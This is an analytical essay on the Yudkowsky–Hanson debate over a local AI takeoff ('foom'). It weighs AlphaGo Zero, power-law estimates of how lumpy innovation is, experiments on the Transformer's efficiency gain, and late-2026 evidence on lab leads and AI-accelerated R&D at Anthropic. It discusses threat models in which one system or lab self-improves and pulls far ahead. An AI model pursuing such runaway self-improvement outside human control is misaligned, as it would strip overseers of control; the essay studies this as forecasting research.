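Almost all the evidence so far comes from innovation in general, such as papers, patents, oil refineries and bridges. Someone who expects a local takeoff can accept every figure and still reply that AI is different. Hanson recognised this in 2016, when he wrote on Overcoming Bias that people who expect a local takeoff must think experience with ordinary products and software is a misleading guide to the software behind the first human-level AI. In October 2017 Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind had produced some evidence for that view.

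### AlphaGo Zero

The first version of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose good moves and a second to judge positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations of the game. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks. It learned by playing against itself, without handcrafted features or human games, and after three days it was stronger than any human. It ran on four TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks.

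Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, compared this with Hanson's 2008 position as he remembered it, which was that accumulated knowledge matters more than architecture, so a newcomer with a better design could not quickly overtake everyone. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge that Go players had accumulated over centuries, and the program got better.

Hanson had also expected AI to depend on components from many specialised firms, which would stop any one lab from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need them. Yudkowsky thought others could not immediately build an equivalent system because Google's chips were not generally available, because DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas, or both. Neither reason involves a single large innovation, so this part of his case is more about how one lab can get ahead than about whether innovation is lumpy.

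Yudkowsky's last point was about speed. In two years, Go programs went from being no threat to professionals to being so strong that there was little point in playing them. His 2008 argument had relied mostly on self-improvement, but Go programs improved this quickly without it. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against it.

He expected the objection that Go is a closed world, where a program can generate all the practice it needs, whereas facts about the real world take time to gather. He answered that human players had the same rules and board, and still needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He said that anyone who assumes the real world is slow to learn about should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

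Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general tools exist. Computer scientists have found many. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are far better than people at particular tasks in many areas, but all such tools together had not come close to human-level AI. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the details of those combinations matter much more than the architecture. Finding another tool would be decisive only if it were the last one needed, and he doubted that simple tools alone would ever be enough. He agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

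One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than an addition to existing methods, because its design made unnecessary much of the complicated game-specific knowledge that earlier programs relied on. This seems right, and it is some evidence against Hanson, who expects capable systems to need complexity. But the evidence comes from a game that a computer can simulate perfectly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 comparison of the two men's predictions, notes that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, needed to start from human games.

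Hanson also estimated at the time that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. Language models have made that look far too long, but he could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right about its lumpiness.

Yudkowsky complained that no result in a narrow field could count against Hanson's view, because Hanson could always say that things would change once systems became general. Overcoming Bias quotes Yudkowsky asking on Sam Harris's podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson pointed to the citation test and said that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one.

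### What one extreme event should change

That remark belongs to his comparison with earthquakes, in which a single big event hardly changes the estimated distribution. How much it should change depends on how many events are already on record and how extreme the new one is. For a power-law tail, the standard estimate of the exponent from $n$ events is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{n}{\sum \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}$$

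where $x_i$ is the size of each event and $x_{\min}$ is the smallest size in the tail. A new event adds 1 to the top of the fraction and the logarithm of its relative size to the bottom.

Suppose there have been 50 AI advances and the estimate of alpha is 2. The logarithms of their sizes, measured relative to the minimum, add up to 25. An advance ten times the minimum size adds 2.3 to that sum, so the estimate becomes 51 divided by 27.3, or 1.87. The table gives this and other cases. The third column is the chance of seeing at least as many events of that size if alpha really is 2. The last column is the chance that any given advance will exceed 1,000 times the minimum under the new estimate.

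| Added to the 50 events | New estimate | Chance if alpha is 2 | Chance of an advance over 1,000 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | – | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One at 10 times the minimum | 1.87 | 40% | 1 in 400,000 |
| Two at 10 times | 1.76 | 10% | 1 in 190,000 |
| One at 100 times | 1.72 | 0.5% | 1 in 150,000 |

Hanson's reply works well for a single event at ten times the minimum, which is not unusual among 51 events and barely changes the estimate. Even an event at 100 times the minimum shifts the estimate by only 0.28, about one standard error for a sample of 50.

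The last column supports his position less. The dispute is about the chance of an enormous lump, and a small change in the exponent changes that chance a lot. After one event at 100 times the minimum, an advance ten times larger than that becomes nearly seven times as likely as before, though it remains very unlikely.

Earthquakes are also an overly favorable comparison because seismologists have recorded so many. With 5,000 recorded events instead of 50, one event at 100 times the minimum size would lower the estimated exponent only from 2 to 1.997. AI has no such catalogue, though the dataset Hanson asked for in 2016 would have been a start.

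The formula ignores the order of events, but two lumps in a row should matter more than two far apart, because a run suggests that the distribution itself has changed. If alpha is 2, there is a 10% chance that at least two of 52 advances will be ten or more times the minimum, but only about a 0.5% chance that two such advances will come one after the other. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came within two years of each other, but they came from the same lab and played the same game, and the second was a redesign of the first, so they are closer to one event than to two. The Transformer, which came out in 2017 like AlphaGo Zero, is a better candidate for the second lump. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the Transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the model.

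### How extreme AlphaGo Zero was

Whether AI research could be an exception depends on how jumps are measured. One option is years of progress, which the AI Impacts survey of past technologies used, counting only jumps of at least ten years. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs were gaining about one rank a year and might beat the human champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, roughly eight years ahead of that trend and so short of the survey's threshold. AlphaGo Zero was stronger, so it would be further ahead of the trend.

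Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses data from Katja Grace that mostly contradict Yudkowsky's argument that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is small on the scale of possible minds, so AI should cross it quickly. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually for a long time, but then, as Slate Star Codex recounts, they went from never having won a professional game to being overwhelming world champions in six months.

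Progress looks much more dramatic when measured by playing strength. Go and chess players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. According to a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AlphaGo Zero rose from about 2,400, roughly the rating of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best, between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That was less than a threefold increase in computing, yet the hour-40 version would lose to the hour-15 version only about once in 10,000 games. This measures how fast one program learned, not how much better its design was than rival designs. According to the same comment, the final version used a larger network and seems to have needed more computing to pass the same ratings.

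Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, is a rare case where progress has been broken down into individual changes. According to a reader of Hanson's 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, the winning program had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were smaller. The largest single change made up about a fifth of the year's gain, which is lumpy but would not have put the program out of its rivals' reach.

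A small innovation can also have a large effect. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an earlier AI with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later one's ability. He said AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go, which resembles the example of the ten-part machine. The page also raises the question of how progress looked inside DeepMind. If its engineers tried many designs, each a little better than the last, outsiders saw a jump partly because DeepMind published only the final result.

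Hanson accepts that AlphaGo was a lump. He told AI Impacts that it did not fit a model in which all teams make equal progress all the time, but that it was consistent with the lumpiness of computer innovation over the previous 70 years. This seems fair if the jump is measured in years, but it is harder to defend if the jump is measured in playing strength. Hanson cares most about the range of tasks an advance improves, and a Go program counts for very little by that standard.

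### How many pieces intelligence has

In the same interview, Hanson connected the size of innovations to the size of the things they improve. Suppose a mind is a collection of tools, and each innovation makes one tool better by some percentage. The more tools there are, the less any one innovation improves the whole, as in the earlier example of ability in 100 or 1,000 areas. So someone who believes in big lumps also believes that intelligence is simple, in the sense of having few pieces.

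Hanson thinks it has many. He said that in schools, firms and countries, the most general tools provide only a little of the total value and specific ones provide most. He acknowledged the reply that AI researchers have found only small lumps because they have not yet reached the essential part of intelligence, but asked what reason anyone has to believe that such a part exists.

Hanson suspects that people think about intelligence in terms of its most academic examples. They picture the mathematician John von Neumann and assume he must have been better in five basic ways rather than 100,000 small ones. Physicists and mathematicians like to find a few powerful ideas underlying their subjects. But he thinks there are better data on organisms, firms and nations, which compete through many small things.

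The origin of a belief is weak evidence about whether it is true, though. General intelligence has also appeared in one case.

Yudkowsky attributes humans' ability to build cities, which their close relatives the chimpanzees lack, to a better brain architecture. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him from the original debate as saying that human brains are four times as big as chimpanzee brains, but that most of the differences are almost certainly algorithmic. He has also observed that people can design cars without having a part of the cortex specialized for it, as they do for vision.

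Hanson, following research on cultural evolution, told AI Impacts that a human who grew up without any culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. Humans can accumulate discoveries by copying one another, which requires watching a neighbour closely, mapping the neighbour's movements onto one's own body, and having enough fine control to repeat them. Speech requires finer control of the mouth. Each of these abilities looks like a modest improvement on something chimpanzees already have, and the two species' brains have much the same architecture in fine detail. Hanson thinks humans passed a threshold at which these abilities were good enough for culture to build up.

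This concedes to Yudkowsky that a small innovation can have an enormous result, since on Hanson's account a few modest changes to a brain led one species to dominate the planet. Hanson's defence is that the result came slowly and from many people. In the original debate he imagined a group of humans with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, and argued that ordinary humans would still outcompete them because they have everything that civilisation has built up.

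That is convincing about people, but less so about AI. Developers can train a model on a large part of what humans have written, so an AI that passed a similar threshold would not have to wait many thousands of years for a culture to accumulate. But its rivals could learn from the same texts, so culture would speed up the winner without giving it anything the others lacked.

### An undiscovered learning algorithm

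Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, takes the human case much further. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to language. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has used one to build a program with anything like its abilities.

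Byrnes concludes that human-level AI could run, and even learn from scratch, on a single consumer graphics card. He also concludes that getting from the new approach's first impressive results to AI that far exceeds humans in nearly everything would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress in language models, puts the work needed to cross the same gap at millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, one small team could cross it before most people had noticed.

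Hanson had in effect replied to the argument from the cortex in 2019. He told AI Impacts that a typical program of 100,000 lines might spend 90% of its time running 100 of them. A brain runs all its parts at once, so the code it uses most should take up most of its volume. A scientist could therefore understand 90% of the brain as one simple algorithm and still be missing nearly all the code, which would sit in small structures that are rarely used but still necessary. A uniform cortex fits this theory as well as it fits Byrnes's.

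The genome limits how much hidden code there can be, which supports Byrnes's argument, but that limit still allows for more than one or two pieces. A commenter on his post suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. An early AI system with only a few of them might be very expensive to run, or no better than an unskilled worker, and researchers would then need a long time to find the others.

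The same commenter argued that the brain can't be an all-or-nothing design, because evolution works through small changes and each of the brain's innovations must have been useful when it appeared. Another reader replied that engineers developed steam engines step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine one piece at a time may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The reply seems right on this point. Evolution shows that a smooth path to the brain exists, but researchers who copy the brain need not follow it.

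Another objection is that a simple core can still take years to develop. One researcher pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet it took many years to get from there to the present systems. He expected a weak version of any new approach to come first, probably alongside language models and on very large computers. He also expected that, well over a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a graphics card, someone would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research.

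Byrnes replied that the weak version would not attract much attention, because it would have to do something language models can't before anyone cared, and by then it would be nearly finished. He compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Once such a program reaches the level of a skilled human, which takes a lot of work, getting it far beyond takes little more. He also argued that a gradual rise requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove but still lets the system do impressive things, and he couldn't think of one. His critic suggested efficiency, because the first working version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a brain, and closing that gap would take time.

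Byrnes admits that history mostly counts against his view, because when a technology promises huge profits, people rarely find a breakthrough that others could have found many years earlier. He lists exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians have not solved despite a million-dollar prize, but whose proof might turn out to be elegant.

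He has since looked for support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he contrasts two views of machine learning. In the first, researchers who take up a new approach soon come close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. In the second, efficiency depends on a long list of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise it by a factor of hundreds or more. He estimates that better learning algorithms have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and one correction to how developers size their training runs, and he takes this as support for the first view. If that view is right, a team that found a new approach would soon exhaust the easy gains, and rivals would have little time to react. He calls the analogy with language models weak evidence either way.

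### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* goes through the collected debate and scores the claims that later events provide evidence about. The scores depend on which man's readers would have been more surprised by those events.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hand-built database of facts (the Cyc project) a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
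| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Is human knowledge dispensable, given the right architecture? | No | Largely | Unclear |

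Overall, the evidence slightly favors Hanson. The questions about sharing matter most for a local takeoff, because they concern whether a lead stays private. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as those of earlier technologies had, and most of the field did settle on neural networks and then on the Transformer. An improvement to the Transformer now helps with speech, images and text. The same generality would let one lump improve many tasks at once, which is some evidence against Hanson's view that most of the value lies in specific tools. Rivals can also copy only what they know about, and the commenters in 2023 took it for granted that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how GPT-4 worked.

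The result is clearer for computing power. The computing used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and most of the gains depended on that growth. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly from 1996. Byrnes's claim about a graphics card revives that guess for a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

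AlphaGo Zero learned Go without data from human games. GPT-4 is much more general, and its developers trained it on a large share of everything humans have written. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section.

Yudkowsky has also claimed that he correctly predicted simple designs would work across many fields, and that Hanson did not expect anything like GPT-3. According to the comparison, simple designs now do work this way, but it found no clear statement of the prediction in the original debate. Yudkowsky did say that about ten insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human level. Hanson thought that powerful architectural insights were rare, and that tools also need thousands of small ones.

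Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, and the comparison counted this in Hanson's favor. A commenter disagreed, writing that the Transformer was one very simple idea and that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with much more computing power and the engineering to make that possible. He added that the first system to reach a given level usually contains many hacks that later developers find they can drop. He bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code and at most two new ideas beyond GPT-3.

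If he is right about hacks, a count of contributions made soon after a breakthrough will be too high, and progress will look smoother than it was. This is the reverse of the refinery case, where the later improvements were worth more than the original invention. The comparison's author answered that the two sides might not be disputing the same claim, and separated four:

- Improvements in AI will be incremental. This is too vague to score.
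- Many different people, in different places and years, will make the improvements. This favours Hanson.
- The final design will be elegant. This favours Yudkowsky, if anyone can say what "elegant" means.
- Researchers can tell a deep insight from a clever hack at the time. Yudkowsky's argument seems to need this and Hanson's does not, and the author thought it might depend on the technology.

The second claim matters most for a local takeoff. Two ideas could account for most of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 without giving anyone a lasting lead, if rivals had the same ideas or soon found them. If most of the difference came from computing power, the advantage went to whoever could pay for it. Hanson separated this cause of unequal results from lumpy design in his list of November 2008.

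## How much one change of architecture has been worth

One way to tell lumpy design apart from unequal resources is to hold resources fixed and change only the design. Hanson proposed an experiment of this kind in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers tended to diagram a system's architecture as boxes and give the design much of the credit. He thought most good systems were good because their builders had done a lot of work on them. Researchers could check this by building systems with different architectures, putting different amounts of effort into each, and comparing the results.

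Architecture obviously makes some difference, he said, and the argument is about whether that difference is 1%, 10%, a factor of two or a factor of 100. A 10% gain is worth a team's effort, but it would hardly change when advanced AI arrives. If the difference is a factor of 100, somebody could find a better architecture and suddenly be 100 times better than everyone else.

### Compute-equivalent gain

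A claim like "100 times better" needs a unit. Researchers who study language models mostly use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which computing power would have to grow to match the benefit of a better algorithm. If an old method needs 1,000 hours on a chip to reach a certain error rate and a new method needs 250, the compute-equivalent gain is 4.

The gain can vary with scale. If the old method needs 100,000 hours to match what the new method achieves in 10,000, the gain at that scale is 10. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function $f(C)$ of the old method's computing power $C$, such that the new method reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$. If the old method stops improving altogether, no amount of computing power will let it catch up, and the gain is undefined.

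A large compute-equivalent gain can be a modest gain in performance. A language model's loss measures its error in predicting text, and part of that loss is irreducible because text can't be predicted perfectly. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, using ten times the computing power cut the reducible part of a Transformer's loss by only about 19%.

### Small changes and one big one

The experiments compare the Transformer with the design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier text in its window and learns which parts matter for the next word.

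Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time in a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They adjusted the learning rate for each version and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same loss.

| Component | Newer choice against older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Where each layer rescales its signals | Before the main computation instead of after | 1.87 |
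| Rule for updating the parameters | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| How the model encodes word order | Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Function inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| How each layer rescales its signals | RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| How the learning rate changes during training | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

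The separate gains in the table look like the small contributions in Hanson's general claim, and they combine to give less than the table suggests. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four of the components set back to roughly their 2017 versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient when they compared curves fitted to many runs, and 2.7 times when they compared single runs. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with a predicted 21.7.

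Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it wouldn't fit. Measuring the engine's importance this way would exaggerate it, as it would for every other part. Ablations therefore overstate the parts' total contribution. On a logarithmic scale, the separate gains of the four components add up to more than four times their joint gain. The refinery example has the same problem, since the credit each invention gets depends on which one the analyst imagines removing.

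### Why the gain grows with scale

The researchers then trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20 million for the LSTM. A tenfold increase in computing power cut the LSTM's reducible loss by about 14% and the Transformer's by about 19%, so the gap between the designs widens as the runs get bigger. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the loss the smallest runs reached, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. Extending the curves to the largest budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times.

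They extended the curves again to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, where the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers is worth a factor of 352. Changing how extra computing is divided between model size and training data is worth another factor of 3.7. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 putting most of it into larger models, advice that went wrong partly because it came from small models, and DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that model and training data should grow in equal proportion. All the other improvements multiply the gain by 2.6, which includes a factor of two taken from other papers for models that use only some of their parts at a time. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360.

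Because the gains multiply, the researchers assign credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. By that measure, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total. The switch is a lump by any definition used here, and the result is closer to Hanson's factor of 100 than to his 10%.

Extrapolating to the 2023 budget weakens this conclusion, because that budget is roughly 100,000 times larger than that of the biggest experiments, which took three days on eight graphics cards. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by up to 25% also moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at the scale where the researchers measured them. The two big changes account for most of the gain throughout that range.

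Hanson's question about effort is harder to settle. Gundlach and colleagues gave both designs the same search for a good learning rate, but researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Such knowledge can make a large difference. The recommended settings for LSTMs include dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and turning it off cut one small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If the LSTM's fitted curve holds for a model that small, the improvement is worth about eight times the computing power, as much as the gap between the two designs at the smallest scale. The published comparison already includes that fix, but there may be others that nobody has found, and they would shrink the gain credited to the Transformer.

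Measures of training efficiency also leave out a lot of small work. Some of the components in the table matter mainly because they stop training runs from failing. Faster code saves time without changing the number of operations, and training a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful at almost the same loss. A count that included this work would be less lumpy.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

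Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of language models and concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling in efficiency roughly every eight months. In 2025 Whitfill argued that this figure is about ten times too high, which would make it around 2,200, because models with larger budgets also tended to look more efficient and the comparison did not separate budget from efficiency.

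Gundlach and colleagues reached 3,360 from experiments, which lies between these figures. That leaves a factor of 6.5 to reach 22,000, which they suggest could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, or a long tail of improvements they did not test. Hanson would expect such a tail. But even if small improvements filled the entire gap, the Transformer would still account for about 59% of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

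The results of the two methods differ more on who benefits. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues find less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for data and other changes they did not test. A developer with a small budget has therefore seen algorithms improve at about the pace of computer hardware, while the largest developers have seen gains of thousands of times.

Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of successive large Transformers rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap between the two widens as training budgets grow, but it does not rise at all relative to an ordinary modern Transformer. A single idea from 2017 can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress, so a smooth rise in efficiency is not good evidence that many separate ideas produced it.

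### One lump or several ideas

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017, but most of the Transformer's parts are older. By 2014, researchers were using attention, a mechanism for looking back at earlier text, alongside recurrent networks such as LSTMs to improve translation systems. Shortcut connections between layers came from image recognition. The 2017 paper's contributions were removing the recurrent network, running several attention operations in parallel, and finding network proportions that trained well.

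If all this counts as one innovation, it accounts for 72% of the measured gain. If it is split into five equal ideas, each accounts for about 14%, but that would be misleading if the ideas work only together. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the Transformer's scaling advantage remains when one of them is missing. The experiments show that replacing the later refinements barely changes the scaling, so the crucial step came in 2017 or before.

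Within a fixed design, progress can look the way Hanson describes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants at one point had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each. They changed almost every part of the system. The ranking is based on training time rather than the number of operations, so the factor of 15 includes gains from faster code, which the experiments above leave out.

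The Transformer was also only one cause of progress. Over roughly the same decade, the computing power used for language models grew about ten-million-fold. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the algorithmic gains but about 24% of the total when this growth is included, which is still a very large share for one innovation.

### Three years of growth

The Transformer looks like a much smaller jump when measured in years of progress. According to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite, developers of notable models have been increasing their computing power about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain is worth about three years. The survey of past technologies counted only jumps of ten years or more, so it would have excluded the Transformer, the best-documented lump in the history of language models.

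Three years is still a serious lead if nobody can copy the idea. In 2017 a rival using LSTMs would have needed 77 times the computing power to match a well-funded team with a modern Transformer. A small team, like the one in Hanson's sketch of foom, would have gained much less from being the only one with the idea. At the scale of the smallest training runs in the experiments, a rival could have kept up by using eight times as many chips. The small team might not even have recognised the idea's value, because it looks unremarkable without expensive training runs.

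Google's researchers published the design, so we can't tell from this case how long they could have kept it secret. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Google had a strong model too, though *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) judged it overrated. Inventing the architecture did not keep Google ahead. This fits Hanson's expectation that AI developers will share a great deal, at least for the years when large companies still published their best ideas.

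### Leads at the end of 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch regarded the result as above trend, but it is tiny compared with the jumps people have in mind when they talk about foom.

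The lead lasted about a week. On 17 November Hong reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have copied it in eight days, so the two companies must have reached the same level independently, using similar methods and resources.

Earlier models had been just as close. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering, 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues, whose benchmark covers eleven valuable fields such as chip design and law, also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall and found it weak at software engineering.

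Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up with the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models on sale. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Even the longer gap is much shorter than the three-year lead that the Transformer would have given if it had been kept secret.

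These comparisons have two weaknesses. An index built from many benchmarks averages out a jump in any single ability. It also covers only released models, and a lab could be much further ahead with a model it hasn't released.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks at one such lab, Anthropic, between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. They tentatively guessed that help from AI caused about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

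Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

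In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family above its previous top family, Opus. If that step accounted for the whole improvement, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could defend this explanation, but that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

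On either reading, most of the change is in the rate of progress, which fits the model in which advances speed up later advances. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. A rival that started level and kept to the old pace would now be about a year behind, measured at that pace. OpenAI's best public model matched Anthropic's, so OpenAI evidently either sped up too or started ahead.

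METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also bears on the objection that citations miss whatever firms keep secret. It discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company's stated reason was to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. So at least one leading lab believes it knows things that would help its rivals. That knowledge might be a new idea or only figures on what works and how well, but either way it will not appear in citation counts.

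### Hanson's forecast of 2019

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. This forecast, which people sometimes cite as a failure of his views on lumpiness, relied on two separate estimates. One was of how much work was left and how fast researchers were getting through it. The other was of lumpiness, which determines how far the true date might stray from the expected one.

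Low lumpiness is equally compatible with an expected wait for AI, as of 2019, of 150 years or of 15. With his figure of 10% either way, a 150-year wait would mean AI arrives between about 2154 and 2184, and a 15-year wait between about 2032 and 2036.

To estimate the remaining distance, Hanson relied mainly on asking researchers who had spent 20 years in one part of the field how far their own area had come in that time. If it had come a tenth of the way, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. He trusted this more than the usual forecast of 40 or 50 years, because people answered forecasting questions inconsistently. When one survey asked when most people would lose their jobs to machines, the predicted dates were about twice as far away as when it asked when machines could do nearly everything.

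He had other reasons too. Earlier booms in AI had also produced impressive demonstrations and then faded. Computers had long had more computing power than a cockroach's brain, but no machine could do everything a cockroach does. He had studied ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of American jobs were, and found that the factors that predict automation had hardly changed in 20 years.

If human-level AI had been a century away in 2019, AI would have covered about 7% of the remaining distance by 2026. Instead, the best models could do a large part of some professional jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the work by the standards that apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Their successors still fell short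 of the standard for an employee in November, so human-level AI had not arrived, but few people would now call it a century off. Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put AI less than a year away from improving itself without human help.

Hanson's answers in the interview suggest what went wrong. Asked about forecasts based on growth in computing power, he said that computing power is not enough, citing the cockroach as an example. He added that the matter depends on whether machine-learning systems like those of 2019 could do nearly everything if they were big enough and had enough data. Developers then made them much bigger and got much further than he expected. He had also said that past rates of progress are a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same. The amount of money going into AI changed, so the old rates stopped being a guide.

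The low estimate of lumpiness has held up better than Hanson's expectation that people would see human-level AI coming. The architecture experiments count against the low estimate, because one idea produced most of the measured gain in training efficiency. But the gain was worth about three years of growth in computing power, it spread to everyone, and the best public models have stayed close together. As for Hanson's expectation, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

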